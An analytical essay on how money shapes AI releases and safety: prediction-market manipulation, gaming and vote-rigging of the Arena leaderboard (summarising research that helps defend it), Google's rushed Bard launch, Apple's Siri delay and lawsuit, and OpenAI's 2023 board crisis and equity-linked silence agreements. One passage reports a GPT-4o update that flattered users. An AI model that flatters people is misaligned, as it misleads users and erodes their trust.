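The clearest data on settlement manipulation come from bets on Bitcoin. In February 2026 Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price rises over a five-minute window. At first the contract settled on a single price reading at the end of the window. Someone who had bet on "up" could buy Bitcoin in the last few seconds, push the price above its starting level and win the bet.

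In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), of Stanford and Singapore Management University, found signs that traders were doing this. They examined trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, whose price closely tracks the reading that settled the contract. After the launch, net buying or selling in the last ten seconds of each window rose by about 50%. The jump was nearly four times as large in windows where the bet was almost even, and the price then partly reversed within ten seconds, whereas a move caused by real news would have lasted.

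Dai and colleagues classed the 10% of windows with the most unusual late trading, about 1,600, as manipulated. In these windows, when the late trades went against a side with a 90–100% chance of winning, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal windows. They identified 821 of roughly 243,000 wallets as likely manipulators. Those wallets made $8.2 million in the manipulated windows over two months and roughly broke even in the others. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million.

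Some of these results would appear even without manipulation. A large late trade against the favourite will overturn more bets whatever the trader's motive, and the study picked out the 821 wallets partly by their profits, so it was bound to include some that were just lucky. A change in the contract's rules provides a better test. In August 2026 Polymarket began to settle these bets on an average price, soon taken over the final 60 seconds, which meant that a push in the last ten seconds moved the result only a sixth as far. The burst of late trading largely disappeared. The same method had flagged 921 wallets that made $7.4 million in manipulated windows in the 79 days before the change, and those wallets made $8,000 in the 79 days after it. Lucky winners would also have made less in the second period, but luck does not explain why the late trading faded.

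When a contract settles on a news report, bettors may find it easiest to put pressure on the reporter. On 10 March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near the city of Beit Shemesh. Traders had wagered more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. Intercepted missiles did not count under the rules, so some who had bet on "no" wanted Fabian to write that only fragments had fallen, as he recounts in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill* (2026).

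The first emails were polite. Then someone circulated a forged reply in which Fabian appeared to agree to a correction, and one bettor offered another journalist a share of the winnings to persuade Fabian. A man calling himself Haim said Fabian was about to cost the bettors $900,000, described Fabian's family and told him, "You are the only one responsible for your life." The Washington Post reviewed one of the threats, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026). Fabian did not change the story and went to the police. Polymarket condemned the threats, banned the accounts and promised to give their details to the authorities.

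Contracts on AI releases are open to similar pressure, since news reports can settle them too. Someone who can edit a developer's website might make an unreleased model look available. Polymarket Explorer's *Next xAI Model* lists a contract on the next model from Elon Musk's company xAI, with rules that guard against this by not counting placeholder text or labelling errors on the site.

### A chief executive who settled bets by speaking

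Manipulating the outcome of a bet can be very easy if the event is trivial. On 30 October 2025, Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended a call with investors by reciting "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". Traders had bet about $84,000 on which words would be said on the call, according to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025). They bet more than $80,000 of this on Kalshi and roughly $4,000 on Polymarket, according to Legal Sports Report's *Predictions Integrity Questioned As Coinbase CEO Reads Markets*.

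Armstrong said afterwards that he had done it on the spur of the moment. He had complete power over the outcome, but there is no evidence that he or anyone at Coinbase had bet on it. His action cost him almost nothing, whereas moving the launch of an AI model can be very expensive.

### "Best AI model" contracts

AI companies have more direct influence over contracts on which of them has the best model. These contracts usually settle according to the text leaderboard of Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena. A visitor to the site types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores on a scale like that of chess ratings. A model that leads another by d points should win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their contests.

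On 24 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,539 points, ahead of two other Google models, Argon (1,528) and Neon (1,523), according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026). By the formula, a model with an 11-point lead, like Carbon's over Argon, would win only about 51.6% of their contests. When two companies' models are that close, a small bias in the votes could decide the bet.

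The contracts settle at a fixed moment. For December 2026, Kalshi checks the leaderboard at 10 a.m. New York time on the 31st, and Polymarket checks it at noon. Kalshi's contracts each name a model, while Polymarket's name a company and pay if any of its eligible models comes first. Arena's ranks allow for statistical uncertainty, so models with similar scores can tie for first place. Both exchanges then break the tie by raw score, and Polymarket uses the unrounded figure, so a fraction of a point can be enough. If companies are still level, Polymarket picks the winner by alphabetical order, a rule that also appears in the contract reproduced in Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October?*

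Kalshi (2024) also filed terms for a contract on the gap between the scores of OpenAI's and Google's best models. Robinhood's *Best AI this week* offered a weekly bet, which gives a manipulator more settlement dates to target. An average over the whole month would be harder to manipulate than a single reading, for the same reason averaging worked for Bitcoin.

### What a company could do

A company can influence the result by choosing when to release a model. Developers may test models on Arena privately before launch, so a company may already know that its next model would take first place. If the company launches it on 29 December instead of 2 January, it may win December's bet for anyone who backed the company, provided the model gathers enough votes in time. A launch close to the deadline doesn't always matter. When Google released Neon on 18 November, the company already held the top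 of the leaderboard with Carbon and Argon, so Neon made little difference to Polymarket's November contract.

A company can also submit a version of a model that it has tuned to win votes. In April 2025 Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with an Arena score of 1,417, which put it in second place. The score came from an "experimental" chat version, not the model people could download. Arena said Meta should have made this clearer. Arena also published more than 2,000 of the contests, and its early analysis found that style and tone had influenced voters. The downloadable version later came 32nd. Second place would not have won a "best model" contract, and no evidence connects the episode to betting.

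*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 variants before the Llama 4 launch, and argued that a company can test many variants and publish only the best score. Suppose a company submits 27 equally good variants and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average, almost twice Carbon's lead over Argon. Votes cast after the launch should gradually remove this advantage, but a contract that settles a few days later leaves little time for that.

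The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data from Arena's contests, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. Developers can use that data to learn what voters like. Arena disputed parts of the analysis and said that private testing was open to every developer.

Arena tightened its submission policy after the Llama episode. Since 2025, its default ranking has also adjusted for the length and formatting of answers, which can win votes without making an answer more accurate. But the Kalshi and Polymarket contracts settle on the unadjusted ranking, which is easier to game.

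Tuning a model to win votes becomes a safety matter if the company releases the tuned version to the public. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter users, and partly blamed the extra weight it had given to users' thumbs-up ratings. A company trying to rank first on Arena might make the same mistake, whether or not a bet was involved.

Changing a model's name is less useful, because Kalshi's terms say that a contract follows a model if its developer renames it.

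### What outsiders could do

People with no connection to an AI company can vote on Arena, either themselves or using software. If a model has 10,000 votes and has won half its contests, about 330 extra votes for it would raise its score by 11 points. But voters can't choose which models they see, so if the model appears in one contest in a hundred, a cheat would need about 33,000 contests to cast those 330 votes.

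Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a method that needs fewer votes. Because every model's score depends on all the others, a vote between two other models can also raise the target's rank. In simulations based on about 1.7 million real votes, a few hundred rigged votes were enough to move a model up.

A cheat must also work out which model wrote each answer. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) identified the model more than 95% of the time. They estimated that roughly a thousand votes could change the rankings in an offline copy of the site, then worked with Arena to strengthen its defences. Bot checks, limits on voting and searches for unusual voters make rigging more expensive, but a patient group with many accounts could still evade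 them. Neither paper shows that anyone has rigged the live leaderboard to win a bet.

Arena's staff could affect the ranking more than any voter could. A year-end contract in Solflare's *Which companies will have a top-ranked AI model this year?* bars trading by employees of the organisation that supplies the ranking and by anyone with important non-public information. The second group should include developers who have seen their own private scores.

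### Whether the bets are worth it

Trading in Polymarket's monthly contract fell from $36.3 million in December 2025 to $4.2 million in October 2026, when Kalshi's version drew about $97,000, according to DeFi Rate. These totals overstate what a manipulator could win, because they count a contract each time it changes hands and include bets on companies with no real chance. Of the $4.7 million traded on Polymarket's October 2025 contract, $1.1 million was on Microsoft, which had no model near the top, and $417,000 was on Google, which won.

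Vote rigging could still be profitable. Suppose a bettor buys 100,000 contracts on the second-placed company at an average of 20 cents, then spends $10 on each of 1,000 rigged votes. The total cost is $30,000 and a win pays $100,000, so the scheme makes money on average if it works more than 30% of the time. The bettor would have to find enough sellers at that price and avoid attention from Arena and the exchange. Such rigging would mislead people about which model is best, but it would not change how a developer tests or releases a model.

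The sums are trivial for a company. All the trading in December 2025 comes to less than 2% of the $2 billion that a release earned in the first section's example. A company also has stronger reasons than a bet to want first place on the leaderboard, since a high rank attracts customers and investors. But a profit of $80,000 could tempt an employee who chooses which variant to submit or helps to set the launch date.

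No public evidence shows that any AI company, or any employee of one, has moved a release date because of a bet. Launch dates could provide a rough test. If they are unrelated to monthly contracts, about one launch in ten should fall in the last three days of a month. A much higher share would be suspicious, but companies also hurry to finish work before the end of a quarter, so investigators would also need to find the bets.

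## What the stock market did to Google's Bard and Apple's Siri

Far less money is at stake in prediction markets than in the stock market. In February 2023 Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion of market value in a day after its new chatbot, Bard, made a mistake in an advertisement. In March 2025 Apple's shares fell 4.8% in one trading day after the company postponed an improved version of Siri, its voice assistant. Other news also moved the shares on those days, but an executive might conclude from the falls that investors punish companies both for hurrying, as Google had, and for being late, as Apple was.

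### Google's rush to answer ChatGPT

The Bard episode is still one of the better documented cases of a large company loosening its safety reviews under pressure, although models were far weaker in 2023 and Google renamed Bard Gemini a year later.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google had a similar language model but had not opened it to the public. According to CNBC, Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff in December that the company had to move more conservatively than a start-up because mistakes would do more damage to its reputation. Google soon became less cautious. *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin for A.I. Fight* (Grant, 2023) described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept and to create a "green lane" for faster ethics reviews.

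Google announced Bard on 6 February. Its advertisement included an answer from Bard that wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. A telescope in Chile took them in 2004. Reuters reported the error on 8 February, the day Google held an event to show off its AI. Alphabet's shares closed at $99.37, down 7.7% from $107.64, according to IOL's *Google’s parent company loses more than $100 billion* (2023).

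Bard opened to the public on 21 March, at first through a waiting list in the US and Britain. Alba and Love (2023) described the preceding weeks in *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say*, drawing on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former staff. One employee had called Bard "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it. Testers had found that it gave dangerous advice on landing a plane and scuba diving. Members of the AI risk review team concluded that Bard was not ready, but their manager, Jen Gennai, overruled them. Gennai said the decision was not hers alone and that a group of senior leaders had approved a limited, experimental launch.

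Opening Bard to the public was a safety decision, and the executives who made it owned shares. But Google had decided to take more risk before its share price fell, so the fall cannot explain that choice, though it could have influenced the launch in March. The staff who spoke to Alba and Love mainly blamed the race with OpenAI, which fits the hypothesis that financial stakes add little to the pressure from competition.

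Investors may also have been reacting to that race. In a story carried by The EastAfrican as *Alphabet shares dive after Google’s chatbot gives incorrect answer* (2023), Reuters linked the fall to worries that Google was losing ground to Microsoft, and said Google's event had "failed to dazzle". Microsoft had just announced that it would build ChatGPT's technology into its Bing search engine, and its shares rose 3%, according to The Conversation. Fortune (2023) reported a week later that Microsoft's demonstration of Bing had also contained errors, but Microsoft suffered no comparable loss. The comparison is imperfect because Microsoft depends much less on search, but it suggests that investors cared less about the wrong answer than about what it implied for Google's position. An executive who interpreted the fall that way would have had a reason to move faster.

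Alphabet's shares have since both risen and fallen on AI news. They rose about 5% the day after Google announced its first Gemini models in December 2023, and fell more than 4% on 26 February 2024, days after Google suspended Gemini's ability to draw people because it was producing historically inaccurate pictures. On 24 November 2025, amid enthusiasm over Gemini 3, they rose about 6%, while the Nasdaq Composite index rose nearly 3%.

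### Apple's promised Siri

Apple showed its new Siri at a developer conference on 10 June 2024. The assistant was supposed to draw on a user's messages and other personal information, understand what was on the screen, and carry out tasks across several apps. Apple's shares fell about 2% that day and rose about 7% the next.

Apple first advertised the features as "coming this fall" and later advertised its wider set of AI tools, which included them, as "available now". It used the features to promote the iPhone 16, which went on sale on 20 September. In January 2025 Tim Cook, then chief executive, told investors the improved Siri would arrive "over the next several months". On 7 March Apple said the work would take longer than it had thought and that it expected to release the features "in the coming year". It also withdrew a television advertisement that showed them working.

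Apple appears to have had good reason to wait. *Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026), which the law firm Kessler Topaz Meltzer & Check filed for Apple's shareholders, quotes reports that the new Siri was inaccurate on nearly a third of requests and that senior executives had found it did not work as advertised. Apple called this a matter of quality, but an assistant that acts on people's private data and often misunderstands them could also do some harm, for example by sending a message to the wrong person.

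Apple therefore held back an unreliable product even though doing so put iPhone sales, about half its revenue, at risk. Investor pressure more plausibly explains the early announcement. Analysts had been asking for months when Apple would catch up in AI, and several predicted that a better Siri would persuade people to replace their phones. A senior Apple director later told staff the delay was embarrassing because "we showed people before". The features slipped again in February 2026, when reports suggested some would move from March to May and others to September, according to PYMNTS's *Apple Asks Judge to Toss Claims It Misled Investors*.

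### How an event study works

A share price responds to everything investors learn in a day. An event study tries to separate one piece of news from the rest. The researcher first takes an earlier period, often 120 to 250 trading days, and estimates how the share usually moves with the market:

R = α + βM + e

Here R is the share's daily return, M is the market's return, α is the share's usual drift, β measures how strongly it follows the market, and e is whatever remains. On the day of the news, the abnormal return is

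A = R − (α + βM).

The researcher then checks whether A is large compared with the usual size of e. MacKinlay (1997) explains the method in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*.

The table applies a rough version to both companies. It assumes that α is zero and β is 1.2, and uses the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, as the market. The shareholders suing Apple blame each of its four share price falls at least partly on news about Siri.

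| Company and dates | News | Share price | S&P 500 | Expected move | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, 8 February 2023 | Bard's error | −7.7% | −1.1% | −1.3% | −6.4% |
| Apple, 10 March 2025 | Siri delay | −4.8% | −2.7% | −3.2% | −1.6% |
| Apple, 12–13 March 2025 | Morgan Stanley cuts its iPhone forecast | −5.1% | −0.9% | −1.1% | −4.0% |
| Apple, 3 April 2025 | Newspaper column on late AI products | −9.2% | −4.8% | −5.8% | −3.4% |
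| Apple, 1–5 May 2025 | App Store ruling and an update on Siri | −6.4% | +1.5% | +1.8% | −8.2% |

The market's own drop accounts for two thirds of Apple's fall on 10 March, the first trading day after it announced the delay. The remaining 1.6% could easily be chance. If e has a standard deviation of 1.2%, about 95% of ordinary days have an abnormal return between −2.4% and +2.4%. Apple was worth about $3.6 trillion, so even a real loss of $80 billion would fall within that range. Brav and Heaton (2015) warn in *Event Studies in Securities Litigation* that a study of one company on one day can miss a large effect. A result that looks like chance therefore doesn't prove that the news had no effect.

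A large abnormal return can also mislead. On 3 April, Apple's shares fell by much more than their usual relationship with the market would predict. But President Trump had announced sweeping tariffs the evening before, and Apple made most of its iPhones in Asia, which explains the fall far better than a newspaper column does. In early May, investors were weighing Cook's admission that Siri needed more time alongside a ruling that threatened Apple's App Store revenue and a forecast of higher tariff costs.

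The shareholders' best evidence is from 12 and 13 March. Morgan Stanley, an investment bank, blamed the Siri delay when it cut its forecast, and Apple's abnormal return over the two days was just outside the usual range of about 3.4% either way. The bank had surveyed iPhone owners who did not buy the new model, and about half said the delay in Apple's AI features had affected their decision. The complaint's introduction overstates this by calling the delay their primary reason.

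Alphabet's 6.4% abnormal fall is unlikely to be due to chance. But the method cannot separate the effects of the error, the dull event and Microsoft's progress, because investors were weighing all three at once. The result also depends on the days chosen. Alphabet's shares had risen almost 5% on 7 February and fell another 4% on 9 February, so they lost about 3% over the 7th and 8th but nearly 12% over the 8th and 9th.

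Researchers get more reliable results by averaging over many events or companies, because unrelated news tends to cancel out. With 25 independent events, the random error in the average is a fifth of that for one event. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) found that after ChatGPT's release, shares of US companies whose staff did work that generative AI could affect outperformed those of less exposed companies by about 0.4 percentage points a day. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) found that long-term US bond yields fell on average around major model releases in 2023 and 2024, and stayed lower for weeks. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that investors had lowered their expectations of growth, or now thought extreme outcomes, including human extinction, less likely.

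Neither study measures whether investors reward a developer for releasing early or punish it for waiting. Measuring that would require a sample of early releases and delays by publicly traded developers.

### What Apple's shareholders must prove

Eric Tucker, an Apple shareholder, sued the company, Cook and two finance chiefs on 20 June 2025, according to MacRumors' *Apple Sued by Shareholder Over Delayed Siri Features Allegedly Lowering Stock Price* (2025). *Tucker v. Apple* is now part of a larger case led by South Korea's National Pension Service, which manages more than $900 billion. The larger case covers people who bought Apple shares between 3 May 2024 and 1 May 2025, and adds claims about the App Store.

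The shareholders rely on Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act and the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which prohibit fraud in buying and selling securities. They must prove six things.

1. Apple made a false or misleading statement about something important to investors.
2. It did so knowingly or with extreme recklessness.
3. The statement was connected with the purchase or sale of shares.
4. The shareholders relied on it. In a busy market, courts usually presume this, because the price reflects public statements.
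5. They lost money.
6. The falsehood caused the loss. The shareholders must link it to the fall in price, which is why both sides in such cases hire experts to run event studies.

The second requirement, intent, is hard to meet even at the start of a case. The complaint must support a "strong inference" of intent that is at least as convincing as any innocent explanation. The shareholders say Apple barely had a working prototype when it showed the new Siri. Apple replies that the shareholders have no proof it knew in June 2024 that the features would be late, and it disputes that fraud caused the price drops, according to Firstpost.

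The shareholders also point to executives' pay. Cook received a $12 million bonus, the maximum, for the financial year that ended on 28 September 2024, and days later sold $50 million of newly vested shares. He had a financial stake in what Apple announced and power over it. But the iPhone 16 had been on sale for only about a week of that financial year, so hype about Siri could have added little to the sales that his bonus depended on. Cook had also arranged the share sale on 24 May, before the Siri announcement in June. That weakens the suggestion that he timed the sale to exploit the publicity, although as chief executive he would have known in May that the announcement was coming.

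The sixth requirement affects both whether the claim succeeds and how large it is. If a billion shares qualified, compensation would be $11.6 billion for the whole fall of 10 March, but about $3.9 billion for the abnormal part shown in the table. A court might still find that the Siri news caused only some of that abnormal part.

No court has ruled on whether the case can go ahead. Apple asked the judge to dismiss it in February 2026. On 17 July the judge paused it until the Supreme Court rules on the App Store dispute, and set a hearing for 2 February 2027, according to Kessler Topaz Meltzer & Check's *Apple Inc. (NASDAQ: AAPL) Securities Fraud Class Action*. In a separate suit by iPhone buyers, a judge gave preliminary approval to a $250 million settlement in July 2026, according to MacDailyNews' *$250 million Siri delay settlement approved* (2026). The settlement provides for payments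 of up to $95 per device, according to Miller's *Apple Siri settlement* (2026).

### Why companies may promise less

Finishing a product late is not securities fraud unless the company promised a date when it knew, or recklessly ignored, that it was unlikely to meet it. An earlier suit against Apple shows how narrow the successful claims can be. Shareholders accused the company of hiding weak iPhone sales in China. The judge dismissed most of their claims but let them sue over Cook's upbeat comments on demand in November 2018, because he had made them days before Apple told manufacturers to cut production (Carrier Management, 2020). Apple agreed in 2024 to pay $490 million to settle.

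US law also has a "safe harbour" for forecasts, which generally protects a listed company if it attaches a meaningful warning or if shareholders can't prove that it knew the forecast was false. Saying "We expect to release the model this spring, but testing may delay it" is therefore much safer than saying "available now", which is a claim about the present. Apple's shareholders argue that most of the statements they object to were about the present. The safe harbour does not cover forecasts made in connection with an IPO, so an AI company has particular reason to avoid naming release dates while it is going public.

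Saying nothing carries even less legal risk. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence cannot support a claim under the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements. A company can be liable if omitting a fact makes its statements misleading, but it does not have to announce a date.

Publicly promising a release date can make a rushed launch more attractive. In the first section's second example, release earns the company $0.3 billion but adds an expected accident loss of $0.5 billion, so the company prefers to wait. If missing a public deadline would cost it another $0.3 billion in lawsuits and lost sales, waiting becomes the more expensive choice. A company that never named a date avoids that cost and can give safety testers more time, but customers, regulators and independent researchers get less warning of what is coming.

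The same rules apply to what a listed company says about safety. If it tells investors that testing found no serious dangers when it knows otherwise, and its shares fall when the truth comes out, investors can sue. That discourages lying, but a company can also reduce its risk of being sued by publishing fewer details of its tests.

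## Employee shares at OpenAI in 2023 and 2024

OpenAI's shares have never traded on a stock exchange, so its employees learn what their shares are worth mainly when investors offer to buy them. One tender offer was weeks from completion in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. A popular explanation for the threat is that employees were protecting their payout. Six months later, the public learned that OpenAI had been using shares to discourage former staff from criticising it.

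### Five days in November

A non-profit controlled OpenAI in 2023, and its directors could dismiss the chief executive without investors' approval. When OpenAI (2023) announced the chief executive's dismissal, it noted that the independent directors held no equity in the company. Employees, however, held profit participation units, which were rights to a share of future profits that staff and investors treated as shares.

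Much of what is known about the crisis comes from the many private messages and hours of sworn testimony made public in *Musk v. Altman*. In that case, Elon Musk, a co-founder, accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission for profit. The judge dismissed his claims in May 2026 after an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors removed Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. They said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered their oversight, but they gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Greg Brockman, the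 company's president, lost his position as chairman. He and three senior researchers resigned that day.

Investors had no vote on the board, but over the weekend they began pressing for Altman's return. They included Thrive Capital, which was leading the tender offer, and Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion. In early 2023 Microsoft was aiming for a $92 billion return, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). That equals the combined profit caps in its three deals with OpenAI, which Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (2026) lists from a filing by Musk's lawyers: $20 billion on the first $1 billion, $12 billion on the next $2 billion, and initially $60 billion on the last $10 billion.

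On Sunday the directors stood by their decision in a statement and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video site Twitch. That night Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team there. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had offered to hire every OpenAI employee, according to The Verge (2026).

By Monday, 745 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join Altman at Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought him back. Murati was the first to sign. Sutskever signed too and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who had removed Altman to stay on the board, where Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, and the economist Lawrence Summers joined him.

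### How much the tender offer explains

The timing of the tender offer fits the financial explanation well. The offer valued OpenAI at $86 billion, about three times its value in April, and investors expected to complete it as soon as December. *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*, by Clark, Holmes and Victor, reported that by Saturday three former employees who had planned to sell no longer expected the sale to happen, or expected a lower price. The sale was back on within hours of the agreement on Altman's return. HRKatha reported that staff had until 5 January to decide whether to sell, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024) reported the sale's completion in February.

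The size of the sale fits less well. The Information reported that investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of shares, and possibly more, from employees and other holders. During the crisis Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, texted Altman and Nadella that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's vested shares. A $1 billion sale would therefore have turned at most 4% of the employees' equity into cash. Divided equally among 770 people, $25 billion is about $32 million each, though founders and early staff held far more than newcomers.

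Many signatories probably had little to sell. OpenAI had about 375 employees at the start of 2023, so at least 370 of the 745 had joined that year and probably had few vested shares. In the next tender offer, a year later, only people who had received their shares more than two years earlier could sell, according to Fortune (2024). If the 2023 sale had a similar rule, at least half the signatories could not have taken part.

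However, they stood to lose the value of their unsold and unvested shares if the company collapsed. Suppose an employee's shares are worth $5 million if Altman returns, but $500,000 if the board refuses to reinstate him and most of the staff leave. A signature that raises the chance of his return by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $4,500 on average. Signing carried little risk, because employees had to quit only if the threat failed, and Microsoft had promised them jobs in that case. Someone with no opinion of Altman and nothing to sell in December would still have had a financial reason to sign. That reason got stronger as colleagues signed, because their departure would ruin the company, so money may explain the last few hundred signatures better than the first few dozen.

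### Loyalty, process and Microsoft's offer

Some of the people who signed took a risk that owning shares doesn't explain. Carter (2023) reported in *OpenAI staff are putting their visas at risk* that several were in the country on work visas, which they could lose by quitting. That is evidence of loyalty to Altman or to colleagues, although a job at Microsoft would have reduced the risk. Some may also have signed out of fear. Toner said in 2024 that many employees had worried about retaliation if they did not support Altman.

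The letter was mostly about how the board had behaved. Its signatories told the directors that the process "has jeopardized all of this work and undermined our mission and company", in a passage AIChief quotes. They also objected to the board replacing Murati after two days. People worried about money might well complain about process because it sounds better, but others with different interests made the same complaint. Nadella testified that he never got a clear account of Altman's lack of candour, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Sutskever, who had helped run the process, testified that it was rushed and that the board was inexperienced. He had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way.

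Microsoft's offer weakens the financial explanation in one respect. If Microsoft had paid $25 billion for everyone's shares, the staff would have been about as rich there as at OpenAI and had little financial reason to insist on Altman's return. Lightcap's message is evidence that executives had worked out the price, but doesn't prove that Microsoft had agreed to pay it. On Tuesday, after nearly everyone had signed, Microsoft's chief technology officer publicly promised to match OpenAI compensation.

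Microsoft's offer had a clearer effect on the directors. They had removed Altman because they did not trust him to run OpenAI under their supervision. By Monday, if they held firm, he would probably lead most of the same researchers at Microsoft, where the non-profit had no authority. A director who cared only about safety and owned no shares could reasonably have preferred to take him back. Microsoft's offer therefore best explains why the three directors without shares gave way. The employees' $25 billion helps to explain why almost all of them threatened to leave.

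Toner at least considered letting the company fail. Sutskever testified that when executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be contrary to its mission, Toner replied that it would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever disagreed with her.

### The director with $4 billion

Sutskever is the only director who could have changed his mind because of his own money. His vested shares were worth about $4 billion, based on Lightcap's figures. In a deposition in October 2025, Musk's lawyer asked him whether, on the Saturday after the dismissal, he had been concerned about losing his equity. Sutskever said he had not. His own lawyer told him not to say what the equity was worth. Sutskever said he withdrew his support for the dismissal because he thought OpenAI would otherwise be destroyed.

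Sutskever's stake cannot be the whole explanation, because he owned the same shares when he voted to remove Altman. He had considered the move for at least a year, and testified that he was waiting until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. But he misjudged the staff's reaction. He may have thought on Friday that his shares were safe and realised by Monday that they were not, and the question about Saturday does not rule that out. Either a wish to save OpenAI or a wish to save $4 billion of its shares would have led him to sign the letter.

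Murati gave a similar reason for wanting Altman back. According to Particle News, she testified that he had not told her the truth about a safety review, but that she supported his return because the company was at "catastrophic risk" of falling apart.

Several witnesses still had money at stake when they testified. Sutskever estimated his holding at about $7 billion in May 2026, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). In his deposition, he said OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. Josh Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, acknowledged under cross-examination that his shares were worth more than $10 million, The American Bazaar (2026) reported. Toner and McCauley had no shares, but they had an interest in showing that they had been right to dismiss Altman.

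### Whether the dispute was about safety

OpenAI has consistently said that Altman's dismissal was not about safety. Lightcap told staff the day after the dismissal that it had nothing to do with the company's safety practices, and Shear denied that the board had acted over any specific disagreement on safety. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024 without publishing a report, also found that product safety was not the cause and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

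McCauley's deposition, which Heath quotes, gives a different impression. She agreed that six incidents had contributed to the decision:

1. Altman was slow to add an AI safety expert to the board.
2. He told the directors that a safety board had approved three improvements to GPT-4, when it had not approved them all.
3. He did not tell them about a test of GPT-4 in India that went ahead without a safety review.
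4. He did not tell them before OpenAI released ChatGPT.
5. He falsely claimed that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board.
6. He falsely claimed that OpenAI's legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo, a newer model, did not need a safety review.

Four of the six concern safety reviews or safety expertise. The safety board was a group from OpenAI and Microsoft that examined risky releases before launch. Murati's testimony supports the complaint about GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever had made the same complaint in a 52-page memo to the independent directors, but he admitted in his deposition that he had relied on Murati's account and did not know whether the model had gone through the review.

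Toner testified that the board had deadlocked over adding a safety expert, and that Altman generally proposed people with commercial start-up experience. She also said the directors had learned that Altman owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund while he was supposed to be a director with no financial interest in the company. Fortune (2026) reports that at the trial she said there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern that included resistance to oversight.

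The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. No evidence has emerged that the directors were trying to stop a particular launch or had discovered a dangerous model. They worried that they could not rely on what Altman told them, including about safety reviews. His return did not itself release or delay a model, but it determined who would make those safety decisions. It also removed two directors who had complained about missing safety reviews.

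### Shares as the price of silence

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement, including a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or disclose that the promise existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke the promise, could lose all their vested shares. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Piper's reports and Altman's response.

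Departing employees normally keep their vested shares, but OpenAI's documents let it cancel them. The documents also let it exclude former employees from tender offers, which could leave them with shares they had no practical way to sell. In two cases that Vox examined, the departing employee had seven days to decide.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, refused to sign. He had quit after losing confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He estimated that his vested shares were worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth, and expected to lose them.

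The day after Piper's first report, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power over employees' shares. The signature doesn't prove that he knew, because a chief executive may sign papers without reading every clause. OpenAI soon promised never to cancel vested shares, which protected Kokotajlo's too. It also said it was lifting the ban on criticism for former staff who had signed its standard agreement.

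Altman's statement that OpenAI had never taken back any shares, even if true, is weak evidence that the threat was harmless. If everyone signs and keeps quiet, the company never needs to carry out the threat. An employee with $1.7 million of shares who saw a 10% chance of losing them would still face an expected loss of $170,000 for refusing to sign.

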